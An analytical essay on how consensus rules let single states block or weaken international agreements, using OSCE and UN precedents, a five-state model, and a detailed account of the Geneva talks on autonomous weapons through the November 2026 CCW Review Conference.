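# Escaping deadlock in international AI talks that decide by consensus

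## What consensus means and why it lets one state block

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence in several international forums. The best known are the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly. The G7 group of rich democracies and the OECD, an economic organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, have issued principles for AI. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties.

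Much of this work depends on consensus, which means that a text passes without a vote if no participating state formally objects. A holdout is a state that withholds consent from a text most others accept. Talks are in deadlock when at least one state, by withholding consent, prevents the decision that governments convened them to make, whether the talks continue or end.

Consensus appeals to states because none of them can be outvoted on a matter of national security. But it also lets one party to the CCW stop a text that the other 127 want, or make them weaken it until little remains. Diplomats have several ways to end a deadlock, from accepting the weak text to going ahead without the objecting state, but with any of them a proposed rule can lose much of its force before it is adopted. How much it has to lose depends first on what counts as an objection and who decides whether there was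 one.

### What counts as an objection

A standard definition of consensus is "the absence of any formal objection". It comes from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in *Section 4. The Authority*, which sets up a body to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Strict unanimity requires every state to say yes, while consensus requires only that no state formally object. A delegate can dislike a text, speak against it and still let it through, and the delegate's government never has to defend a vote in favour at home.

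Under the 1973 rules of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a Cold War forum that later became the OSCE, an objection blocks a decision only if a delegate submits it "as constituting an obstacle to the taking of the decision". *The Consensus Rule* (2020), a paper by the Helsinki Commission, a US government body, quotes this wording. Delegates can therefore criticize a decision without blocking it. The OSCE also has a silence procedure, in which a decision takes effect if nobody objects before a deadline, but all 57 states must first agree to use it.

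In a vote, by contrast, a state that objects can be outvoted. The Law of the Sea Convention uses both methods. In the 36-member Council of its seabed body, procedural questions need a simple majority, and most substantive ones need two thirds or three quarters. Only a few matters require consensus, including the mining rules, revenue sharing and amendments to the regime itself. If the Council's president expects a formal objection, he has three days to convene a conciliation committee of up to nine members. The committee then has 14 days to look for a text that nobody will block, and if it fails, it must state the grounds for the objection.

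A 1994 agreement changed the arrangement. Its annex, reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library as *Section 3. Decision-Making*, makes consensus the general rule but lets the seabed Assembly vote once members have exhausted all efforts to agree. Matters of substance require a two-thirds majority. A state that holds out still gets a hearing, and perhaps some concessions, but unlike under consensus alone, it knows the others can go on without it.

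### Overruling a lone objector

When the rules provide no vote if consensus fails, the chair may be tempted to declare consensus despite an objection. This happened at the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010. The parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) had negotiated for three years over a package on emissions, finance, forests and technology. When Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who presided, invited them to adopt it, Bolivia's delegate said that he opposed the decision and asked her to respect the UN's procedures for consensus. According to the convention's official record, she ruled that the record would fully reflect Bolivia's position, heard two more statements, one of them from Bolivia, and declared the decision adopted.

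The dispute was over what consensus means. The Third World Network reported that Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that consensus required the absence of explicit objection. Espinosa told the meeting that "consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto." According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010), she said that consensus gives every state the right to a hearing and to due consideration, and that Bolivia had received both.

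Solón was right under the Law of the Sea definition. Espinosa could disagree because the climate parties had never adopted rules of procedure. Since their first conference, they had applied draft rules, except the one on voting. The United States relied on the lack of adopted rules to support her, observing that practice in the climate talks had been closer to "general agreement" than to consensus.

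The outcome at Cancún is weak evidence that a chair has much power to overrule objections. A year earlier, in Copenhagen, a few countries had refused a political accord that a small group of leaders had drafted behind closed doors, and the conference could only "take note" of it, although more than 140 countries later declared their support. At Cancún the objector stood alone, and its arguments won no significant backing from other parties or observers. Most of the room thought the process had been fair, and delegates gave the outcome standing ovations. A chair can apparently overrule one isolated state when everyone else wants her to and the rules leave the question open. Nothing in the episode suggests that she could have overruled the United States or China, whose participation was much of what made an agreement worth having.

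The CSCE went further and wrote an exception into its rules. In Prague in January 1992, its ministers agreed that the other states could act without the consent of a state whose breaches of its CSCE commitments were "clear, gross and uncorrected" (*Second Meeting of the Council*, 1992). This exception, which diplomats call "consensus minus one", covers only political declarations and other political steps outside the offending state's territory. The CSCE used it once, to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992. The OSCE dates the suspension to July, but Zagorski's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) puts it in May. A related "minus two" procedure, which lets ministers send two states in a dispute to conciliation without their consent, has never been used.

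The Helsinki Commission says this record is thin because a country can usually find at least one ally, and often a few more. One ally is enough to block the decision. Discussion of ending Russia's participation in the OSCE, for example, stalled. The organization's chairman, Bujar Osmani, explained that at least 56 of the 57 states would have to agree, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *OSCE countries don't have common opinion on issue of further participation*. He added that many members wanted to keep a forum where they could talk to governments they disagreed with.

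In July 1983, Malta alone held up the concluding document of a CSCE meeting in Madrid. The other 34 states considered pressing Malta by endorsing the agreed provisions in separate national statements, which would have isolated it while leaving the consensus rule formally intact. Malta compromised in September. Zagorski, who recounts the episode, does not show that the plan changed Malta's mind, but it gave the other states a way to endorse the provisions even if Malta kept refusing.

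Proposals for a general exception have failed. In 1994 the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly suggested "approximate consensus", under which a decision would pass with the agreement of 90 per cent of the members and of the financial contributors. Zagorski writes that any such scheme has to settle whether the decision would bind the states that rejected it, whether they would have to help pay for it, and whether the organisation could send a mission to a country that did not want one. If the answer to all three questions is no, he thinks the majority would gain little over deciding by consensus.

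### How the AI forums decide

The main AI forums fall at different points between a pure veto and a pure vote, and their texts carry different legal weight.

| Forum | How it decides | What its texts bind states to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host circulates a declaration and each government chooses whether to endorse it | Nothing in law; an endorsement is a political promise |
| UN General Assembly | One state, one vote, by simple majority or by two thirds on important questions; members pass many resolutions without a vote | Nothing in law; resolutions on AI are recommendations |
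| CCW | Consensus of the parties | A protocol binds the states that ratify it; reports of the expert group bind nobody |
| G7 | Agreement of all seven governments, without votes | Nothing in law; statements are political promises |
| OECD | Agreement of all members; one that abstains does not stop the text, which then does not apply to it | A "Decision" binds members in law; a "Recommendation", the form of the 2019 AI principles, does not |

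*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the AI commitments that come out of these processes as soft law, meaning that governments negotiate them and decide how to carry them out, and no court enforces them. The CCW, listed in the table, can produce a treaty on weapons, but any party can veto it.

Members of the UN General Assembly can vote, but they often seek consensus instead, probably because a recommendation that nobody can enforce draws most of its weight from the number of states behind it. This choice brings back the problem that a vote would solve. Chatham House, the London research institute, warns that the UN's consensus process risks negotiating on AI down to "the lowest common denominator", and notes that critics said the same of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 text on digital cooperation. Nobody has settled how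 a new AI body should decide. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new organisations, leaves open the choice between consensus and simple majority.

### What makes a rule strong

Calling an agreement the "lowest common denominator" is a complaint that it is weak, but strength has several parts, and one can increase while another decreases. Two of these parts, obligation and precision, come from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000). Obligation is how far a rule binds, ranging from a statement of hope to a treaty duty. Precision is how clearly the rule tells a state what to do. "States should promote safe AI" is vague, while "Each state shall have every model above a set size tested before release" leaves much less room for argument once someone has set the size. The article's third element is delegation, which means giving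 a court or other third party the power to interpret and apply the rule. Delegation matters here mainly because it affects whether states comply.

Depth is how far a rule requires states to change what they would have done without it. A government that already tests every large model does not have to change anything if it promises to do so. Coverage is how many of the states that matter have accepted the rule. If the two or three states that host the leading developers stay out of a rule about frontier models, 150 signatures from other states mean little. Compliance is whether states keep the rule. It has to be read together with depth, since perfect compliance is easy when a rule requires no change.

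Consensus is good for coverage, and it also strengthens states' obligations, even where the text is only political. The Helsinki Commission points out that a state cannot later claim it never agreed. According to Zagorski, OSCE governments have regularly used this argument against members that tried to evade a commitment.

Compliance is harder to secure, because a state that cannot veto a decision can still ignore it. In 1991 the CSCE states extended a procedure, now called the Moscow Mechanism, that lets one state with the support of at least five others send rapporteurs to look into human rights in another country, which has a duty to cooperate. Every member had accepted the procedure in advance, so none could veto its use. Turkmenistan in 2002 and Belarus in 2011 still refused to cooperate.

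### Five states and one rule

Consensus reduces the depth of agreements, as a numerical example shows. Suppose five states are negotiating how strict one rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. There is no rule at present, so the status quo is 0. State A wants a strictness of 1, B wants 4, C wants 6, D wants 7 and E wants 8. Each state judges a proposal only by how far it is from the strictness that state wants.

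Each state will therefore accept any rule up to twice its preferred level. A's ideal is 1. Having no rule and having a rule of 2 are both one step from that ideal, so A is indifferent between them and would rather have no rule than one above 2. By the same reasoning, B's limit is 8. The limits for C, D and E are 12, 14 and 16, which are above the top of the scale, so those three would prefer any rule to none.

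Under consensus, the rule can't exceed any state's limit. A's is the lowest, so the strictest possible rule is 2, although four of the five states want at least 4. If agreement among four is enough, the others can leave A out. B's limit is then the lowest, so the rule can be as strict as 8. The four would not necessarily choose 8, because B gains nothing from a rule that strict. They would presumably settle somewhere between B's ideal of 4 and E's ideal of 8, and even 4 is double what consensus allows.

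Arild Underdal called this result the "law of the least ambitious program" in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980). If a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they consider it purely on its own merits, they can do no more together than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

Under consensus, A's position sets the ceiling. If E comes to want 10, the ceiling stays at 2, but if A moves from 1 to 2, the ceiling doubles to 4. A campaign for a stronger text therefore has to persuade A, because making keen states keener won't raise the ceiling.

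If B also wants only 1, agreement among four of the five states permits 2 again, because any four include A or B. "Consensus minus one" goes unused because an exception for one state does not help when two object.

The figure of 8 measures how strict a text the four can adopt, but A has not accepted that text. If A is a minor player, the others have gained a great deal. If A builds the weapons or the models that the rule is about, they may have a strict text that does not bind a state central to the problem.

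### Bluffing, delay and procedure

The example so far assumes that each state knows the others' limits. In real talks, only A's government knows that A would accept 2, and it has a good reason to lie. All five states would accept any rule between 1 and 2, and A likes 1 best. If A can persuade the others that its ideal is 0.5 and its limit is 1, they will offer 1. The bluff halves the strictness of the rule, from 2 to 1, and the other states can't tell it from honest reluctance.

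A chair could test this by proposing a text of 2 and seeing whether A really objects, but chairs often don't. The Helsinki Commission writes that the OSCE's chair may shelve an important decision on the mere threat of a veto, without formally proposing it. Even a formal refusal usually happens behind closed doors. A government can therefore block a decision without leaving much trace, and states that quietly agree with it don't have to say anything.

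Delay also favors the holdout. Suppose the rule will be useful for ten years, and each year it is in force a state gains one point for every step the rule brings it closer to its ideal. B gains two points a year from a rule of 2 and one from a rule of 1. If B has to argue for six years to get a rule of 2, it gains eight points over the remaining four years. It would have gained ten by accepting a rule of 1 on the first day, so B gives in. A gains nothing from a rule of 2 but something from a rule of 1, however late it arrives. A can therefore wait nine years for a rule of 1 and still do better than if it had conceded at the start.

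The OSCE's budget shows how long a deadlock can last. Several states vetoed it, and the organisation worked without an approved annual budget from 2021 until 19 March 2026, as Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*. It ran on monthly allotments based on the 2021 figure of just over 138 million euros. The status quo therefore still provided funding, but inflation reduces the value of a frozen budget, so a government that wanted a smaller OSCE could get one by letting the deadlock continue. The deadlock broke after the United States had demanded cuts of more than 10 per cent and signalled that it might leave.

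A state can also block much earlier, before there is any text. Every negotiating body needs an agenda, rules of procedure, meeting dates and a mandate, which sets out what it may produce and by when. If these also need consensus, an objection to any of them may be enough to block progress, and it attracts less attention than a last-minute veto. At Cancún, an agenda item on whether existing climate commitments were adequate had been in abeyance since the fourth conference, twelve conferences earlier. States can also block changes to the consensus rule itself. At the same meeting, Papua New Guinea asked for the possibility to vote "when all else fails". Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia insisted on keeping consensus, and informal consultations produced no agreement, so the rule did not change.

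Partial reform may only shift the blocking to other decisions. If the OSCE's members took some operational decisions by vote, the Helsinki Commission expects that a state that lost a vote could retaliate by withholding consent on the budget or on new commitments, which would surely still require consensus. The commission's brief calls this "hostage taking".

This leverage depends on nothing happening when states fail to agree. The United Nations' 1982 seabed rules contained an exception. If the technical commission recommended a mining plan and a Council member still objected after conciliation, the plan would be approved unless the Council rejected it by consensus, not counting the state that was applying or sponsoring the applicant. The objector would have had to persuade every other member. The 1994 agreement made rejection easier, and it now takes two thirds of the Council, including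 a majority in each of its chambers. But approval is still the default, so a lone objector still cannot stop a plan that the commission has recommended. States had to agree to this default beforehand, in a treaty.

### What the model leaves out

The five states never change their minds, but real delegates and their governments sometimes do. The seabed body's conciliation committee would be pointless if talk could not shift a position. Persuasion matters more under consensus than under a vote, because a small move by A raises the limit on what everyone can agree to. Its effect is hard to measure, since a state that has been convinced looks just like one that has stopped bluffing. Experiments with groups that must decide unanimously can help a little, because the experimenter knows what each participant stands to gain.

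Reputation also affects whether a state blocks. Blocking alone in public can embarrass a government, which is presumably why the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly recommended in 2019 that the weekly meetings of ambassadors be open to the public. But the embarrassment wears off. *Consensus Denied*, by Hand, Helwig and Schlager, reports that Russia has regularly been the single dissenter in the OSCE, and that other states, seeing the obstruction succeed, "are tempted to play the same game". A reputation for never giving way can even help a state, because it makes the next threat more believable.

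The model also assumes that the holdout wants less than the others and that failure means the same thing to everyone, but neither was true of Bolivia. It complained that the Cancún text was too weak, and Solón told reporters afterwards that the text would replace the Kyoto Protocol, the existing treaty with binding emission targets, with something much weaker, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Bolivia's Representative on Cancún Climate Change Agreement* (2010). In the model's terms, Bolivia thought the status quo was well above 0 and that the new text would lower it. An ambitious state that sees things this way has a good reason to veto a weak agreement.

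Finally, the example has only one rule on the table. State A gains nothing from a strictness of 2 compared with no rule, and nobody can offer it anything else. Real governments negotiate over many things at once, and a state that would never accept a strictness of 4 on its merits might do so in return for money, technology, or a concession in another negotiation it cares about more. Underdal's law explicitly applies where the parties consider a measure only on its own merits.

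## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2014 to November 2026

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are close to the simple case of several states, one rule and no side deals. The parties to the CCW are discussing whether to restrict lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count as one if a human operator still chooses the target.

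Russia has argued most openly against new rules, but even Russia accepts that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. That law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapons they use. States disagree about whether they need further rules for autonomous weapons, and whether those rules should be legally binding.

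### The mandates from 2014 to 2023

The parties held meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every five years or so they hold a review conference, where they take stock of the treaty and decide on new work. At the 2016 conference they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any party may join. The parties adopt the group's mandate by consensus, so states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons and states that oppose one have spent much of the past decade fighting over the wording of mandates.

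In November 2018, states argued until 11:55 on a Friday night, then gave the group another year. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) that the group would have less meeting time and no clear objective, and blamed the consensus rule.

The next big chance came in December 2021, at the Sixth Review Conference. Campaigners had hoped for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but after eight years of debate they did not get one (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*). The parties gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022 and told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called this mandate ambiguous and, in a press release at the time, accused a minority of states, including the United States and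 Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. The parties even required consensus to choose the group's chair, through a written silence procedure (United Nations, 2022).

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding political declaration, so a government that wanted a treaty and a government that rejected one could work on the same list of contents, and each could hope to win the argument about legal force later. The group was to report to the review conference in 2026, though states said they would prefer to finish before the end of 2025.

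Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described the mandate as the lowest common denominator, and suggested that some states wanted a long mandate to keep work from moving to the UN General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. The campaigners offered no direct evidence of that motive. But the mandate did postpone the question that divided the parties, and when the question came back in 2026, the main opponents had not changed their positions.

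### Russia and the rules of procedure

While the group worked on substance, Russia contested the rules for running CCW meetings. Chapter 10 of those rules covers observers, such as campaign groups and regional organisations, which attend without being parties. Russia objects that observers used meetings in 2022 and 2023 to make "accusatory, politicized statements" about states, presumably about its war in Ukraine. In September 2026, its delegate told the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference that chapter 10 gives non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak in plenary, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). He said the parties had discussed the matter since 2023, and he blamed EU countries in particular for rejecting a compromise.

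At the end of 2024, Stop Killer Robots said that the parties could not even agree on their own rules of procedure. A year later, their annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the meeting's president, a Ugandan diplomat, had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short, and delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. Australia (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of itself and 49 other states protesting attempts to deny observers participation, but because the parties decide by consensus, the 50 states could not outvote the objector.

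The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had the right to nominate the review conference's president but could not present a candidate. The Western group then put forward Julien Thöni, the Swiss disarmament ambassador, and the parties endorsed him by silence procedure on 24 June 2026, less than five months before the conference opened.

Thöni's first test came at the preparatory committee, which had to confirm its rules. Russia agreed on the condition that observers keep to their own subjects and accuse no state. Its delegate said the confirmation would be "null and void" if observers ignored this condition, and insisted that Russia's consent set no precedent for the review conference. Thöni took note of the remarks, promised to use his powers while respecting the rights of delegations, and asked whether he could take it that the committee wished to confirm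 the rules. Nobody objected. He had neither accepted nor rejected Russia's condition, which was enough for a three-day meeting, but he would still have to deal with the same dispute in November.

### One text for 128 states

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026. At its second session in 2024 he introduced a single draft, the "rolling text", built from states' proposals, and he kept revising it as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over its three-year mandate, and he also held many informal consultations. He later told the preparatory committee that the text had helped delegates move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions, according to the committee's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He was judging his own work, but a single draft does help in one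 way, because a government that dislikes it has to object to particular words, and others can then suggest alternatives.

The draft of December 2025 opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025); LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems). Delegates therefore risk little by provisionally accepting a paragraph, because they can take it back if the rest turns out badly. Any state can also reopen a settled paragraph in the last week.

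The wording on human control was the hardest part of the draft to agree on. According to a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), the draft developed the concept of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Australia, Germany, Britain and others supported the term, though Austria and Belgium would have preferred stronger wording that included "meaningful". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the term. Russia argued that it had no general relation to international law and that states could interpret it differently. The United States said that the term was new and that the law of war did not require it.

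Support for moving on to negotiations grew quickly. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) was made on behalf of 39 parties, and a version that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted two months later had 44 signatories. Among European governments, France, Germany, Italy and Spain signed, but the United Kingdom, Poland and the three Baltic states did not, although all five had joined Australia's protest about observers. A missing signature does not prove opposition. The Netherlands, for example, probably did not sign because its ambassador chaired the talks.

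According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, helped by a group of African states. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them in August. Sixty-six of 128 parties is a bare majority, which would have won a simple majority vote but was well short of two thirds and not enough for a decision under consensus.

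### The last week of the expert group

The group's final session began on 31 August 2026. On the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that is not an official record, shows how he tried to get the group to accept it.

He asked delegates for first reactions only, not long lists of what they liked or would have liked. "We are 128", he reminded them, and the report had to contain what they could all accept. He did not open paragraph 25, the definition of the weapons, for discussion because he was still working on it. He sent paragraphs 34 to 37, on the human role, to an informal session that evening as a package. Many delegates had told him that they saw these paragraphs as one deal, and a state can more easily justify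 giving way on one paragraph if it gains on another. The informal setting probably helps too, since delegates can make concessions there without a public transcript.

In den Bosch deleted the old paragraph 34 entirely because there was no acceptable verb for it. The paragraph, which according to Austria dealt with manufacturing and other issues, had gone through numerous versions. Some delegations refused "shall" because treaties use it to create duties, and they did not want this text to look like a treaty. The usual alternative, "should", only recommends. In a paragraph about things the law already requires, it could suggest that those duties are optional, and in den Bosch thought it risked watering them down. He said that the matter might return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

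Elsewhere he borrowed language the parties had already accepted, which governments would find hard to reject. He matched the new paragraph 34 to the preamble of the 1980 convention and part of paragraph 37 to the group's 2023 report. He adjusted several other paragraphs to allow for states' different legal obligations. In paragraph 39 he replaced a duty to ensure an understanding of the weapon with a duty to ensure that it can be understood.

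The first reactions were mostly friendly. South Korea said the group had already reached its goal, and Canada could accept the text as it stood. The text was easier to accept because it bound nobody. France and Portugal both pointed out that it was not a treaty, which Portugal's delegate said left "added room for flexibility".

The ambitious states tried to stop further concessions. Switzerland called the draft a minimum and warned that more deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil called further dilution "untenable". In the example of the five states, the keen ones prefer any rule to none, so such a warning would be a bluff. Later events suggest that Switzerland's warning was not entirely serious. Thursday's list of elements ran to at least paragraph 47. In the version that Türkiye cited on Friday evening, paragraph 46 was part of the recommendations, so the list had apparently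 lost at least two paragraphs, though the chair may have merged some. Austria later complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations" had raised changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but it still joined the consensus, as did Brazil and Switzerland.

Late demands work well under these conditions. When a state objects on the last day, the others have little time to find out whether it is bluffing, and they could lose three years of work if they guess wrong.

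On Friday, in den Bosch read an interpretation of paragraph 25 into the record, according to a second United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered, but not adopted, proposals to define the weapons by the purpose of their design or by their primary function. A definition by purpose would let a government exempt a weapon by declaring that it had built it for something else.

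The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, that formation is a specific group, and a system that attacks only that group can fall outside the definition. If they give the system a category, such as any tank in the area, and it works out which objects to attack, it remains within the definition. The distinction is the chair's, but the tank example is only an illustration.

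Türkiye's delegate then said his country would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law. He counted the word "must" in at least six paragraphs, and said it reflected duties that states already had and applied to each state only as far as that state's own obligations went. It seems that states could accept "must" but not "shall". He recalled Türkiye's view that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement in the record.

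The mandate expired that day with the report unfinished, so the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction in which the date stays the same while delegates work into the night. They reconvened at 7.30 in the evening. Because the clock was stopped, the chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the consensus of 128 states that Saturday, before the text was public.

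### What the group cut and what it kept

The main changes appear below. The account of the final text rests on the chair's explanations and on Türkiye's statement.

| Matter | Earlier drafts | At the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention | Kept, with the stress on what the system "is capable of"; leaves room for later understandings |
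| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", apparently without the qualifier |
| Manufacturing and related issues | A separate paragraph, with "shall" and "should" in dispute | Deleted |
| Understanding the weapon | A duty to ensure an understanding of it | A duty to ensure that its use and expected effects can be understood |
| Legal review of new weapons | Among measures "in addition to" states' legal obligations | Kept; in Türkiye's reading, each state reviews under its own obligations |
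| Responsibility and accountability | Included | Kept |

The row on legal reviews reflects an argument from January. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked the chair to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires many states to carry out such reviews, and the organisation did not want these safeguards to carry less weight than the rest of the text. Türkiye is not a party to that protocol, and it used its September statement to protect itself from the opposite risk, that the text would impose other states' obligations on it.

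At the same January consultation, some participants asked to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By September the draft had safeguards on reliability and bias, which Armenia welcomed. Armenia had also wanted language on transfers of the weapons and the risk of their diversion to others, but the draft had none.

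In March, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, planned to make no recommendations and to leave the next step to the review conference, according to a UN transcript. The final report makes two. The first asks the conference to consider and endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and the second asks it to decide by consensus on the possible form of the group's future work. Neither mentions a treaty or rules one out. Türkiye called the qualifiers in the recommendations essential to its consent.

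By the measures of strength set out earlier, the report has good coverage, since the United States, Russia and China did not block it. It is also more precise than anything the group had produced before, at least on the definition. But it has no legal force of its own, and if Türkiye's reading is correct, it adds no new obligations for states, so its depth is close to zero. Human Rights Watch called it significantly watered down but thought progress was still possible in November.

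A week later, Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control and that the group should remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate with "broad support" that would preserve the consensus, and China wanted one that was acceptable to all, but neither asked for a treaty. Three years of drafting had produced agreed paragraphs but had not changed Russia's position on the question that the 2023 mandate had postponed.

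### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced that 98 states backed a binding instrument. This count is not directly comparable with the 66 parties that said in August they were ready to negotiate on the group's text. But if all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would make up more than three quarters of its membership.

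According to *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the main opponents were Russia, the United States and Israel, which objected mainly because they did not want the future instrument to be binding. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, names only the United States and Russia. An exception allowing a decision despite one state's objection would not have helped, because at least two major military powers were opposed.

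Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, said she was disappointed that procedural disagreements had also kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention, one of the meeting's ordinary purposes. The work on autonomous weapons continued, perhaps because both sides wanted some decision on it. Russia had said in September that the CCW was the best place to discuss the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive, so it had its own reason to keep the talks going.

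The conference overran its last day and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and that the parties had settled on another verb. Yeni Şafak gives the verb as "develop", while CNA gives "elaborate", which Nakamitsu also used. The difference probably comes from translation, since RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either. ABC Color reported that the countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, although the objecting delegations had refused that description.

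Under the new mandate, the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument. It must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW.

The 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", but its object then was "possible measures". In 2023 the object became "a set of elements of an instrument", and now it is the instrument itself. Each mandate has brought the group nearer to a finished text without committing the parties to making that text law.

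### A "significant achievement" or a missed opportunity

Thöni and Nakamitsu both called the result a "significant achievement". Thöni (misnamed Thorneycroft by Anews) stressed that after more than ten years of discussion the parties had agreed to start work on an international instrument. The work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. He called the agreement a last-minute deal and evidence that diplomacy can still produce results in a deeply divided world. Nakamitsu was more guarded. She said the glass might be half full or half empty, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. But she said the path to one was "still open" and urged governments to aim for the strongest possible instrument.

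The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, and said states had missed an opportunity. It still wants them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and said delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected that the agreement lacked the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advances. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, expected two more years of delay.

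The two sides hardly disagree about what the parties decided, but they judge it against different alternatives. The people whose job was to get 128 governments to agree saw the outcome as a gain because the conference might have ended with no mandate at all. The campaigners compared it with the treaty negotiations that, by their count, most parties already wanted.

The campaigners seem to have the better case on legal force, because nothing adopted in September or November shows that Russia or the United States has changed its position. Thöni's case is stronger on substance. In 2021 the group had no agreed definition of the weapons and only "possible measures" to discuss. It now has a definition, a set of agreed elements and the task of turning them into an instrument. Any later negotiation, inside the CCW or outside it, could use those elements.

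The two-year delay will do more harm the faster armies adopt the weapons. Activists say some forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though only in select cases so far, according to CNA. States that own few such weapons can give them up more easily than states that have built their forces around them, so waiting may make a rule harder for states to accept. Any recommendation the group makes on legal force will again need consensus, so Russia or any other party can block it in 2028.

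## The AI safety summits and the UN's AI talks, 2023 to 2026

Russia and the United States can each block a text in the CCW, but if either refuses to endorse the host's draft at an AI summit, the declaration goes ahead without that country's name.

No country has a veto at the summits, but this does not necessarily make their texts stronger. Endorsing a declaration creates no legal duty, so its weight depends largely on which countries endorse it. A host that wants both the United States and China to endorse has to write something both will accept, which gives each of them much of the leverage of a veto. The easiest way to satisfy both is to keep the wording general and leave out whatever divides them. The summits have also mostly left military AI to a separate series of meetings.

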